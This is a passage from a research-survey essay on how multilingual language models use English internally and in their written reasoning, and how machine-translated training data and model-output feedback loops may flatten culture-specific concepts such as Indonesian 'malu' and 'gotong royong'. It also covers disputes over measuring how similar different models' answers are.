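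The models received 882 exam-style questions in ten languages, including Indonesian but not English. In the later layers, the ordinary lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two probes did, which favoured the language of the question. The gap between the ordinary lens and the regional probe was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In Apertus, a Swiss model trained on many languages, both probes found little English. The regional probe sometimes placed Apertus's internal states in the region of a third language, neither English nor the language of the question, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account of models using one common language internally.

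Nobody can observe a latent language directly, so none of the three probes can serve as the standard for the others. The tuned lens learns to predict the final state, which is already in the output language, so it may erase English that was really there. The regional probe could be responding partly to the script or to how the text is split into tokens. Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to know which probe is most accurate, and their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

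Some differences between models remained. When translating between languages other than English, Llama-2 assigned substantial probability to the English word, Aya-23-8B assigned less, and Apertus less still. This agrees with the ranking found by Schut and colleagues, in which models with more multilingual training showed less English. The comparison between models therefore seems more reliable than any single percentage. The 71 percent for Gemma measures how often English equivalents appear under one particular lens, not how much of Gemma's thinking is in English.

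Bayazit and colleagues also expected post-training to increase the English signal, because the examples used to turn a text predictor into an assistant are often less multilingual than the pre-training text. They found little systematic change. If post-training makes answers more Western, it apparently does so without making the model's internal states look much more English.

### Copying states between runs

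Activation patching gives stronger evidence than only reading a hidden state, because researchers change the state and observe what happens. They run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from the first run into the second at a chosen layer, and let the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied state carried something that affects the output.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used this method to separate the content of a model's output from its language. They took passages available in many languages and found pairs of translation tasks in which the model did well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might translate a passage well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token, the colon after the name of the target language, from the good run into the bad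 one.

The crucial control was to copy the state from a good run on an unrelated passage. If that works equally well, the state can't be supplying the meaning of the passage. Other tests used the average state of all the good runs, or added the average difference between good and bad runs to the existing state as a steering vector.

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying in a state before layer 15 had almost no effect. At layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English. Copying at layer 15 raised the score for similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 points, and copying at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. The gains were nearly the same, 7.8 and 28.5, when the state came from an unrelated passage. The copied state had therefore supplied only the language, and the model was translating its own passage into English.

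Content appeared one layer later, at layer 17. In pairs where both tasks called for English, copying the state from the same passage at that layer improved the translation by 1.8 points, while copying it from an unrelated passage made the translation 2.4 points worse. The result was much clearer in a four-choice reading test. The researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the state from the correct run into the wrong one. Accuracy was 22 percent when they copied the state at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. When the state came from an unrelated question, accuracy stayed near the 25 percent expected from guessing.

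The choice of a specific language other than English mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24. Qian and Scherrer put it at layer 24 based on closely related pairs, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk or Russian and Ukrainian. In those pairs, however, copying switched the language in only 12 and 8 percent of cases, so this figure is less certain than the others. English, content and target language took effect in the same order in two more models, at layers 18, 19 and 28 in Qwen3.5-9B and at layers 13, 14 and 24 in Llama-3.1-8B, though the changes in Llama were more gradual.

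Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the switch at layers 15 and 16 could be the requested language taking effect, in which case it would not show what happens when nobody requests English. The evidence for a default is that the switch comes later for most other languages, along with a check using the logit lens, the probe that leans most towards English.

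### From an English signal to English concepts

If there is an English default, the patching results suggest that it is the same whatever the text is about, so it looks more like a setting for the output language than a translation of the thought. Such a setting contains nothing about *gotong royong* and can't distort it. However, content becomes available while the setting is still English, before it changes to the target language. The same order would be expected if the model first chose an English word and then replaced it with an Indonesian one.

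Even in that case, the model may lose less than pivot translation does. A hidden state that the lens decodes as "cooperation" is still thousands of numbers (2,560 in Gemma-3-4B), which can encode much that the English word leaves out. Later layers can also use the hidden states of the original Indonesian words, so the limit that the data-processing inequality places on pivot translation doesn't apply inside the model.

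Finding little English in a model's internal layers also doesn't show that English has little influence on its concepts. A model could show no English tokens at any layer and still associate the Indonesian term *gotong royong* with teamwork and efficiency, because it learned most of what it associates with working together from English text.

A language-neutral representation can also homogenize concepts. Dutch and English can share a representation of Ottawa without harm because it is the same city, but sharing one between *gotong royong* and "cooperation" would be a clear case of conceptual homogenization. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses cases in which speakers of two languages disagree only because their words for a concept differ in meaning. A developer who wants the model to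 be consistent across languages will want one concept in such cases, which conflicts with following what each community means by its own word.

The lens could therefore be right about the English words without showing which concepts the model is using. To find out, researchers would have to examine how the state affects the inferences the model draws from an Indonesian word and the advice it gives, and whether these match how Indonesians use the word or how English speakers use its nearest equivalent.

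### Reasoning written out in English

Many current models write out intermediate steps as ordinary text before they answer, and this text is often in English whatever the language of the question. When it is, the written reasoning is closer to pivot translation than the hidden states are, because the model puts the question into English words before working on it. However, the original question stays in the model's input.

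Multilingual models tend to reason in English mainly because of their training material. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), most open datasets of worked reasoning are entirely in English, and the few with long reasoning in other languages consist largely of mathematics. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so it can strengthen the tendency if the model already reasons best in English.

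Reasoning in English gives models an advantage in mathematics and science. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) gave open models school mathematics problems and much harder science questions, and had them reason either in English or in the language of the question. English reasoning was generally more accurate, and the gap was wider on the science questions and in languages with little training data.

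The researchers also found that when the Qwen model QwQ-32B reasoned in English and got a mathematics problem wrong, the cause was often a mistranslation of the question. Such mistakes accounted for 77 percent of the wrong answers in languages with little training data and 30 percent in languages with plenty, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning in English still produced more correct answers overall.

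Much of the advantage turns out to depend on training. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles and mathematics in 11 languages. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to a problem, eight in this case, and makes the better ones more likely. The reward for each answer had the form:

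r = c(1 + f/2 + l/2)

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, f measures whether it has the required format, and l measures whether the reasoning is in the required language. A wrong answer scored zero even if its reasoning was in the required language. The required language was English for some models and the language of the problem for others.

In the languages used for training, English reasoning kept an average lead of only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Earlier studies that forced models to reason in other languages with little or no training had found losses of ten points or more. The gap remained larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or Japanese. Mofakhami and colleagues built a small model that reasons in the user's language more than 93 percent of the time across 60 languages. Reasoning in English is therefore largely a developer's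 choice, and on most tasks in the larger languages, developers could use another language with only a modest loss in performance.

Results on mathematics don't settle what happens with cultural questions, because mathematics has the same answers everywhere. To test cultural questions, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, first trained models to reason in any of 30 languages, using the models' own translations of their reasoning. The models then answered each cultural question twice, reasoning once in English and once in a language associated with the culture, and a judge model scored the answers. The researchers trained the models further on the better version of each answer, which taught them to choose a reasoning language for themselves.

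The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of questions. FORK covers food customs, and CulturalBench covers 45 regions. The last two columns are for the same models with visible reasoning switched off.

| Model | FORK, reasoning | CulturalBench, reasoning | FORK, no reasoning | CulturalBench, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +4.35 | +1.89 | +0.54 | −0.30 |
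| Qwen3-14B | +2.90 | +3.34 | −1.34 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.73 | +0.73 | +0.91 | +1.71 |

The two smaller models became more accurate mainly when they reasoned, as one would expect if the language of reasoning caused the improvement. More accurate recall is a plausible mechanism. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model brought up fewer cultural facts, but 53 percent of them were right, up from 48 percent.

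Ye and colleagues go further and argue that the benefit of a culture's own language persists as models grow, so that English reasoning can never fully replace it. They base this on how often the model did better or worse than the original model on questions where it switched languages. The results for the largest model don't support a claim that strong. Its gains were below one point, and they were larger with reasoning switched off, when there was no reasoning language to choose. Most of the gains may come from the additional training on cultural questions.

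Both sets of questions were also in English, and they tested knowledge with a definite right answer, such as which utensil people use for a dish. When an Indonesian asks for advice in Indonesian, it matters whether the model uses an Indonesian concept as she would, and there is no answer key for checking that.

### Testing what happens to a local concept

Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. He asked about education, responsibility and well-being, and about Indonesian terms that are hard to translate, including *gotong royong*. His study, *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*, appeared in the International Review of Modern Sociology. His university, the University of Puget Sound, has summarized it, and Barkin gives a fuller account for general readers in *AI’s Fluency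 in Other Languages Hides a Western Worldview*.

His most interesting case is *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone might feel it after speaking out of turn in front of elders, and Indonesians cultivate it as well as feel it. All three chatbots mentioned this social side when asked to define the word. But when a question only used *malu* to describe a situation, they treated it as a private emotion. A typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

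Barkin attributes this to the hidden role of English, citing research from Oxford, apparently by Schut and colleagues. His observations don't establish that explanation. The chatbots could have given the same advice because most of the advice they learned from was American, or because the people who rated their answers during post-training preferred talk of confidence. Indonesian self-help writing may also treat *malu* as something to overcome, and there is no baseline without Indonesian advisers' answers to the same questions. Barkin, writing for general readers, gives neither the number of questions nor a scoring method, so his account can't show how common the pattern is.

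The contrast between the definitions and the advice fits a broader finding. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues report in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models often give English-centred answers even when writing in another language, but give much more local ones when the prompt states the cultural context. The models have the local knowledge but often don't use it unprompted. A user could therefore get better advice about *malu* by mentioning that the family is Indonesian, though someone writing in Indonesian would hardly think to mention it.

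Direct tests would have to connect the internal signal to the answer. Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, using one-word questions about translation and national facts, such as the name of Japan's prime minister. They placed passages in various languages before the questions to disturb the latent language, but accuracy did not reliably fall as the latent language became less consistent. On the national facts, the correlations between their inconsistency score and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to 0.98, each calculated from only five points, and some models got almost every question in Japanese or Chinese wrong. These results are too erratic to show that the latent language is unimportant, and facts such as a prime minister's name are not contested concepts.

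A better experiment could combine Barkin's questions with Qian and Scherrer's method. Because the English signal behaves like a single direction that researchers can add to a hidden state, they could subtract it while a model answers an Indonesian question about someone who feels *malu*. As a control, they would subtract a random direction of the same size. Indonesian readers who didn't know which answer was which would then judge whether each one treated *malu* as a matter between people or as a private feeling. If subtracting the English direction made the advice more social and subtracting the random one did not, the latent language would be part of the cause. If the advice stayed the same, the training text and the ratings would be more likely causes, and making the model's internal states look less English would do little to change how it treats *malu*.

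## Machine-translated text and its return into training data

Some of the Indonesian text that developers collect from the web to train new language models was translated from English, much of it by machine. A model trained on this text could give American advice about *malu*, the Indonesian sense of one's place among other people, without any English appearing in its hidden states.

### The marks of translation

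Translationese is the set of features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language. Martin Gellerstam used the term in 1986 to describe Swedish novels translated from English. Human translators produce it too, and it isn't necessarily a fault.

Traces of the source language are the easiest feature to see. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats Gellerstam's example of "a silly thing happened". The literal Swedish, *en fånig sak hände*, is understandable, but a Swede would more naturally write *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened". Translators also simplify, as when "the neighbours trudged home" becomes "the neighbours walked home" in Indonesian. They make things more explicit, turning "It rained. We put off the clean-up" into "We put off the clean-up because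 it rained." They also conform to common usage. GPT-5 translates a film character's remark that a house has "good bones" into Swedish as "good basic prerequisites", although Swedish has a suitable image of its own, "a good frame".

The translation scholar Mona Baker added levelling out, the tendency of translated texts to resemble one another more than original texts do. This is by definition a homogenization of style rather than concepts. Simplification is the feature most likely to affect concepts, because culture-specific words are often the rare, exact ones that translators replace.

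### Why common words win

When the context doesn't show which wording is correct, a system is right most often if it always picks the more common one. In the German firm's letters, always writing *vous* was right 80 percent of the time. Choosing *vous* and *tu* at random in the firm's own proportions would be right only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but always writing *vous* eliminates *tu* from the translations completely.

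Chatbots usually choose words partly at random. A setting called temperature, T, changes each word's probability p to one proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the odds between two words are squared, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, and the rarer word's share falls from 20 percent to about 6.

Dedicated translation systems often use beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step and outputs the best complete one. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) compared beam search with random sampling in Meta's NLLB-200, translating from English into 54 languages and regional varieties. They scored how closely each translation followed the English in wording and structure, from 0 for the freest to 1 for the most literal. Human translations averaged 0.582. The larger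 NLLB model scored 0.615 with beam search and 0.583 with sampling, almost the same as the human average. But sampling also nearly doubled the model's average error score, from 6.9 to 13.3 out of 25, so developers have good reason to prefer the more probable wording.

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, measured machine translation's effect on vocabulary. They trained three older kinds of translation system on proceedings of the European Parliament, then had each system translate the same text again. The French original contains *présidente* (a female president) 1,490 times and the plural *présidentes* eight times. The most accurate system's output contained *présidente* 617 times and never contained *présidentes*. English "president" doesn't show a person's sex, so the system defaulted to the masculine form, which was far more common. The translations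 scored lower than the original text on all nine measures of variety in words and word forms.

### What newer models do

Recent models lose less variety in translation, at least in languages with plenty of text. Kunz and colleagues compared three Swedish versions of 600 sentences from film subtitles by type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. GPT-5's version nearly matched the human one, at 34.8 percent against 35.0, while that of OPUS-MT, a small dedicated translation system, reached 33.0. The annotators had chosen sentences that OPUS-MT translated badly, which exaggerates GPT-5's advantage over it.

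The evidence on technical terms is more mixed. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) examined four medium-sized language models translating between English and French. It found that human translators varied their terms more than the models did in academic prose, often for reasons of meaning, but less in transcripts of speech. Forcing the models to use a glossary's preferred terms made them more accurate and consistent, but removed acceptable variation that they had otherwise kept.

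In fiction, a newer model's translations read less like original English than an older system's. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, trained a classifier to tell original English from translated English by its sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. It classified 27.5 percent of human-translated paragraphs as original English, compared with 21.4 percent for Google Translate and 15.3 percent for TranslateGemma, a small language model built for translation. However, the original English came from novels published between 1800 and 1930, so the machine translations may have scored low partly because their English is modern.

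Models can use a wider vocabulary than people. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, found that every model it tested had greater lexical diversity than the matching human texts in every kind of writing. For emails, where lengths were most comparable, the human score was 101.5 and the models' scores ranged from 107.3 to 149.8. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, explains why this doesn't rule out homogenization. A model has learned from millions of writers, so one of its texts may contain more variety than one person's text. But because people differ from each other, a thousand texts by a thousand people may well vary more than a thousand texts by one model. A measure computed separately for each text can't detect variation between texts.

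Language models still perform poorly on rare terms and in languages with little digital text. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that text by three leading models was less varied than human text in two such languages, Aymara and Bemba, partly because two of the models got stuck repeating themselves. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of Galen's medical and philosophical Greek, found that models translated ordinary exposition well but did poorly on terms that are rare in other Greek texts. The translations remained fluent, so a reader without Greek would have little warning of errors.

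### How training teaches literal translation

Language models produce literal translations even though they are trained on huge amounts of natural text before they learn to translate. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate sample answers. For the study, professional translators marked unnatural passages in translations by models of the GPT-4 generation. Such passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 45 percent of English–Chinese documents and 51 percent of German–English ones.

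When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to polish its own translations, the share of documents this unnatural fell from 43 to 25 percent. Asking for natural wording from the start did not reliably help. They concluded that models had learned to treat "translate" as a request for a nearly word-for-word version, and they looked for the source in a widely used set of training examples. About 40 percent of the English–Chinese examples they sampled, and 34 percent of the German–English ones, were unnatural by the same standard.

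They then tested this explanation by training three versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained on the original examples, one on new GPT-4 translations of the same sentences, and one on the original examples after GPT-4 had polished them. The translators ranked the results for naturalness, with 1 as the best rank. For English–Chinese, the average rank was 2.3 with the original examples, 2.2 with the new translations and 1.4 with the polished examples. GPT-4's new translations hardly helped, so imitating a stronger model could not alone explain the improvement. In one German example, *aufwarten mit* is used to say that amplifiers offer authenticity. The version trained on the original examples wrote that they "wait with an authenticity", while the version trained on polished examples wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity".

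### English patterns in text nobody translated

Models also show English habits when they write directly in another language. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, had six open models describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, Chinese and French, and compared the results with Wikipedia's own text in each language. For vocabulary they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

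JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the word frequencies in the human and model texts, M is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the work on repeated rephrasing also used. Identical frequencies give zero. Two samples of human text differed by 23.1 percent in English and 25.9 percent in Chinese. The best model's English differed from human English by 23.3 percent, nearly the same as the difference between two human samples, while the best model's Chinese differed from human Chinese by 33.3 percent.

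Some of the difference comes from English grammar. A pattern typical of English passives, as in "it was built", occurred 175 times in a sample of native English, 10 times in an equally large sample of native Chinese, and 56 times in Chinese written by Llama-3.1. In one essay, the model described the end of a ping-pong contest with a literal Chinese version of "the winner was announced", a grammatical phrase that Chinese writers rarely use.

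The Qwen models, though made in China, wrote less natural Chinese than Meta's Llama. Guo and colleagues suspect that Qwen learned from more text generated by other models, but they could not check because the developers do not disclose their training data.

An English-like pattern might be a general feature of model prose, unrelated to translation. Valentini, Wright and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). They trained classifiers only on human originals and human translations, then applied them to text by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. They found some translationese in every language, including English, and more in German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto. So part of the signal is general, and part is specific to writing in languages other than English.

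The Pashto result is the least certain, because the sample of native Pashto came from Wikipedia, where some articles may be machine translations. Scores for single texts should also be read with caution, since the graded measure of translationese proposed in *Translationese-index* (2025) had a correlation of only 0.42 with expert ratings.

### From web page to training text

The loop begins when someone machine-translates an English page into many languages and publishes the results. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, copies some of these pages. Developers sort the archive by language, filter it and train a model on what remains. The model learns the translated pages' phrasing, errors and choice of topics, and people use it to produce more pages.

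Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated how much machine-translated text was already online. They assembled 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, each with at least one translation elsewhere on the web. About 57 percent of these sentences existed in three or more languages. The share of the whole web is much lower, because only 9.4 percent of English sentences and 17.5 percent of French ones had a counterpart in another language, and these figures include the originals. However, the researchers concluded that machine translations make up a large part of the online text in languages that have little of it.

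The researchers inferred the role of machine translation from the quality of the sentences. Sentences that existed in two languages averaged 74.5 on an automatic quality scale, and those in eight or more averaged 68.3, as would be expected if people translate carefully into one or two languages and programs translate less accurately into dozens. The pages date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't include what language models have added since.

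The topics of the translated text matter as much as its quality. Opinion and conversational text made up 22.5 percent of the English sentences with a counterpart in one other language, and 40.1 percent of those that existed in eight or more languages. Most of the examples the researchers looked up came from low-quality articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work or deciding to be happy. The articles seemed to have been written in English, probably to earn money from advertising. This suggests a simple explanation for the advice about *malu*: the models were trained on a good deal of translated American self-help. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Indonesian has far more original text online than the languages that Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues worry about most.

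Machine-translated text also enters training data through small editions of Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the Greenlandic edition, people who did not speak the language had used translation programs to produce much of the text. Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found pages that looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were often wrong or unreadable.

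Developers regard Wikipedia as high-quality text and typically repeat it several times in training. In a language with few other sources online, a model may therefore see the same nonsense repeatedly. The damage so far is to online text and to models. Greenlandic is still a living language, and its speakers can tell that the pages are bad, but a foreigner learning the language or training a model on it may not.

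### Rare words in a closed loop

Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term, which researchers now use for several different effects. The relevant effect here is the loss of rare forms. According to Vanmassenhove's summary of the Shumailov team's work, improbable events disappear first, and successive models converge on probable sequences.

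Pure chance is enough to cause this. Suppose that a collection has 1,000 sentences about neighbours working together, and that five of them use *gotong royong*. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences at random, which become the only training text for the next model. If a word has the share p of N sentences, the probability that it is missing from the next N is:

(1 − p)^N

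The probability that *gotong royong* is missing after one round is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 percent. For a word that occurred only once, it is 37 percent. A word that is missing from one round can't return, so the losses accumulate. After ten rounds, the probability of having disappeared is about 42 percent for *gotong royong* and 84 percent for the word that started with one use. A word with 200 uses is almost certain to survive. The risk depends on a word's number of uses rather than its share of the text, so a language with few pages is more exposed than one with billions.

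This model copies words without bias. The decline is much faster if it also outputs probable words more often than their share of the training data. At a temperature of 0.5, a word with a 20 percent share falls to 5.9 percent in the first round and 0.4 percent in the second.

Critics of the collapse argument reply that developers keep old text and that people keep writing. If every collection keeps the original sentences, *gotong royong* can't disappear from the training text, but its share can still shrink. If each round adds as much new model output as there was original text, at the same temperature of 0.5, the word's share falls from 20 percent to just under 3 percent after ten rounds. Fresh human text also keeps the word from disappearing, though it doesn't restore the original share. If half of each new collection is instead fresh text in which people still use the word 20 percent of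 the time, its share of the collection settles at almost 11 percent, while the model itself would use it only about 1.4 percent of the time.

Real training is more complicated because developers filter their data and models use context. Still, the examples show why the reply is much stronger for English than for Greenlandic. English speakers produce an enormous amount of new text, while a small language may gain machine-translated pages faster than its speakers can write their own.

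For style, there is good evidence for several steps in the loop: training on unnatural translations makes a model's translations less natural, models write other languages with English patterns, and machine-translated text is common online. None of these studies follows a real language through the whole loop. For concepts, the loop remains a conjecture. *Gotong royong* could stay equally frequent while the words around it shift from neighbours and obligation to teamwork and efficiency, and counting rare words would not detect the change.

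Researchers could test whether machine-translated text pulls word meanings towards English by repeating Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan's comparison of word meanings, which relied on Wikipedia text. They could run it on each Wikipedia edition as it stood in successive years, with and without the articles that appear to be machine translations. If translated text has this effect, alignment with English should rise most in the editions with the most machine translation, and much of the rise should disappear when those articles are removed.

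### Cleaning the data

Developers can detect and remove much machine-translated text. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues suggest treating sentences that appear in many languages as suspect, and running machine-translation detectors on ordinary web text as well as on paired translations. Small languages need this filtering most, but they also lose the most text to it. The ParaCrawl team, which built a collection of translated web text, told the researchers that simple rules for excluding the output of common translation plug-ins remove most of the material collected for these languages.

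Better examples can also correct a model that has already learned unnatural language. Li and colleagues found that discarding the least natural fifth of the training translations improved both naturalness and accuracy. Guo and colleagues took Chinese answers written by people, had a model translate them into English and back, and trained models to prefer the originals. On one set of questions, this reduced the grammatical divergence of Llama's Chinese from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. They could not do the same for French because they found no suitable open collection of answers originally written in French. Most other languages probably lack such a collection too.

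Communities can check and produce text in ways that filters cannot. Volunteers have checked small Wikipedia editions article by article, and researchers have built a partly hand-aligned collection of Greenlandic texts and their translations. The Open Language Data Initiative provides 6,193 sentences with human translations into 44 languages, including Pashto. But all of these sentences come from the English Wikipedia. A model can learn better Pashto from them, but the subjects and terms are those chosen by English-speaking editors. To learn how Pashto speakers use their own concepts, a model needs text that they wrote for one another.

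## How alike models' answers are

The eight models that translated *Dream of the Red Chamber* came from five companies, yet all lost the image of the steamed bun. If models' answers are this similar on most questions, someone who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini gains little variety, and the supply of answers is more concentrated than the providers' market shares suggest. One passage can't show how common such similarity is, so researchers have put the same open-ended questions to dozens of models. The answers look alike, but how alike is disputed, because the usual measure of similarity is also affected by things unrelated to ideas.

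### Two measures

The usual measure is the average cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings. For two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a larger set of texts, researchers average the cosine over all pairs.

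Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the first entry reflects something all the texts share, such as being casual English, and the other two reflect their subjects. Two texts with embeddings (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. If the shared entry is three times as large, the embeddings become (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) and their cosine rises to 0.9, although the texts still have no subject in common.

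A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two texts means little until we know how similar unrelated texts typically are by the same measure. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that random pairs of Reddit comments averaged 0.92 with the embedding model DeBERTa and 0.11 with mpnet.

The effective number of ideas avoids this geometry. Someone, or another model, first sorts the answers by idea. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different ideas, the effective number is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

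D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Three equally common ideas give an effective number, D, of exactly 3. If the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.639, and D is about 1.9. By this measure, the set is slightly less varied than one split evenly between two ideas. The two sets look very different to a reader, so reports of D should include the share of the most common idea. D also depends on how the answers are sorted into ideas. If the sorter counts *gotong royong* and "cooperation" as the same idea, replacing one with the other leaves D unchanged.

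### When length looks like agreement

Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew a claim made three months earlier that ChatGPT had made conservatives on Reddit write more alike. The claim was based on misleading cosine similarity scores for six million comments from two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Comments by right-leaning users of r/AskConservatives had been growing less similar until December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, when their similarity rose 0.0081 above that trend. Comments by left-leaning users of r/AskALiberal showed no such break. The result held up under several statistical designs, but they all used the same similarity scores and so could not reveal a fault in them.

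Liu and Shu exposed the fault by measuring the average similarity of 20,000 comments twice, first using only the first 10 words of each comment and then the first 150. All the comments had at least 150 words. The average was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, although the comments were the same. That difference is eight times the reported break. DeBERTa's embedding of a comment was an average over its words, so in a long comment the parts specific to individual words tend to cancel out while the shared component remains.

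Right-leaning users' comments shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped getting shorter. The decline in length looked like growing diversity, and its end looked like an effect of ChatGPT.

To see how much of the difference between the two camps length alone could explain, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and month. This placebo reproduced 81 percent of the difference.

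For the corrected analysis, Liu compared comments only with others of similar length and used mpnet, which is much less sensitive to length. The shift among right-leaning users fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, with a 95 percent interval from −0.21 to 0.48. That interval leaves room for a small effect but rules out one of the original size. The difference between the camps fell to 0.04 standard deviations. Left-leaning and right-leaning comments did become more similar between 2019 and 2022, but they had stopped converging before ChatGPT arrived. Nobody has tested what caused this pattern.

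The same error can also exaggerate how much more alike answers have become. On two technical question-and-answer sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, answers seemed to become much more alike after ChatGPT's release, but they had also grown longer, and the length placebo rose even more than the real scores. Liu and Shu rated 31 studies of homogenization for exposure to this problem. They judged 6 of the 12 that compared different periods to be at risk, but only 4 of the 19 that made comparisons at a single time. Careless corrections can also distort results, as in an experiment on people who wrote stories with a model's help, where subtracting the average embedding and rescaling what was left reversed a genuine effect.

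### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of models' answers, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. It compared answers from a single point in time, using a kind of embedding program that Liu and Shu consider fairly safe for such comparisons, but its weakness is the baseline. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, starting "Empower Your Journey".

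As a baseline, the researchers reported that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any sensible answers to the same request would exceed this baseline. Two descriptions of an iPhone case share a subject, a vocabulary and a format, whoever writes them. A better baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

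Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers from 43 of the original study's models by idea, once using embeddings and once using a language model that read the text. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 percent of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So answering the same request accounts for most of the rise in similarity from 0.1 to 0.8, but similarity above 0.8 is still two to three times as common among all pairs as among pairs with different ideas.

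That remaining effect could be an underestimate. Models wrote the answers on both sides of the comparison, so any style they share within a topic also raises the baseline. Different ideas from different people might well score below 0.7.

The two teams also disagree about the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 750 such metaphors and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers, a sculptor in 18.4, a pickpocket in 16.4 and a weaver in 13.6. The shares total more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors. There were also many rarer comparisons, including a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher.

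The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but much of the variety among the rarer ones came from five models that tended to list several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, rivers made up 85 percent and the effective number fell to 1.86. In the original team's data, 90 percent of answers contained a river and only 3 percent contained weaving. The description of two clusters is therefore wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more original, because one dominant metaphor is more uniform than two equal ones would be.

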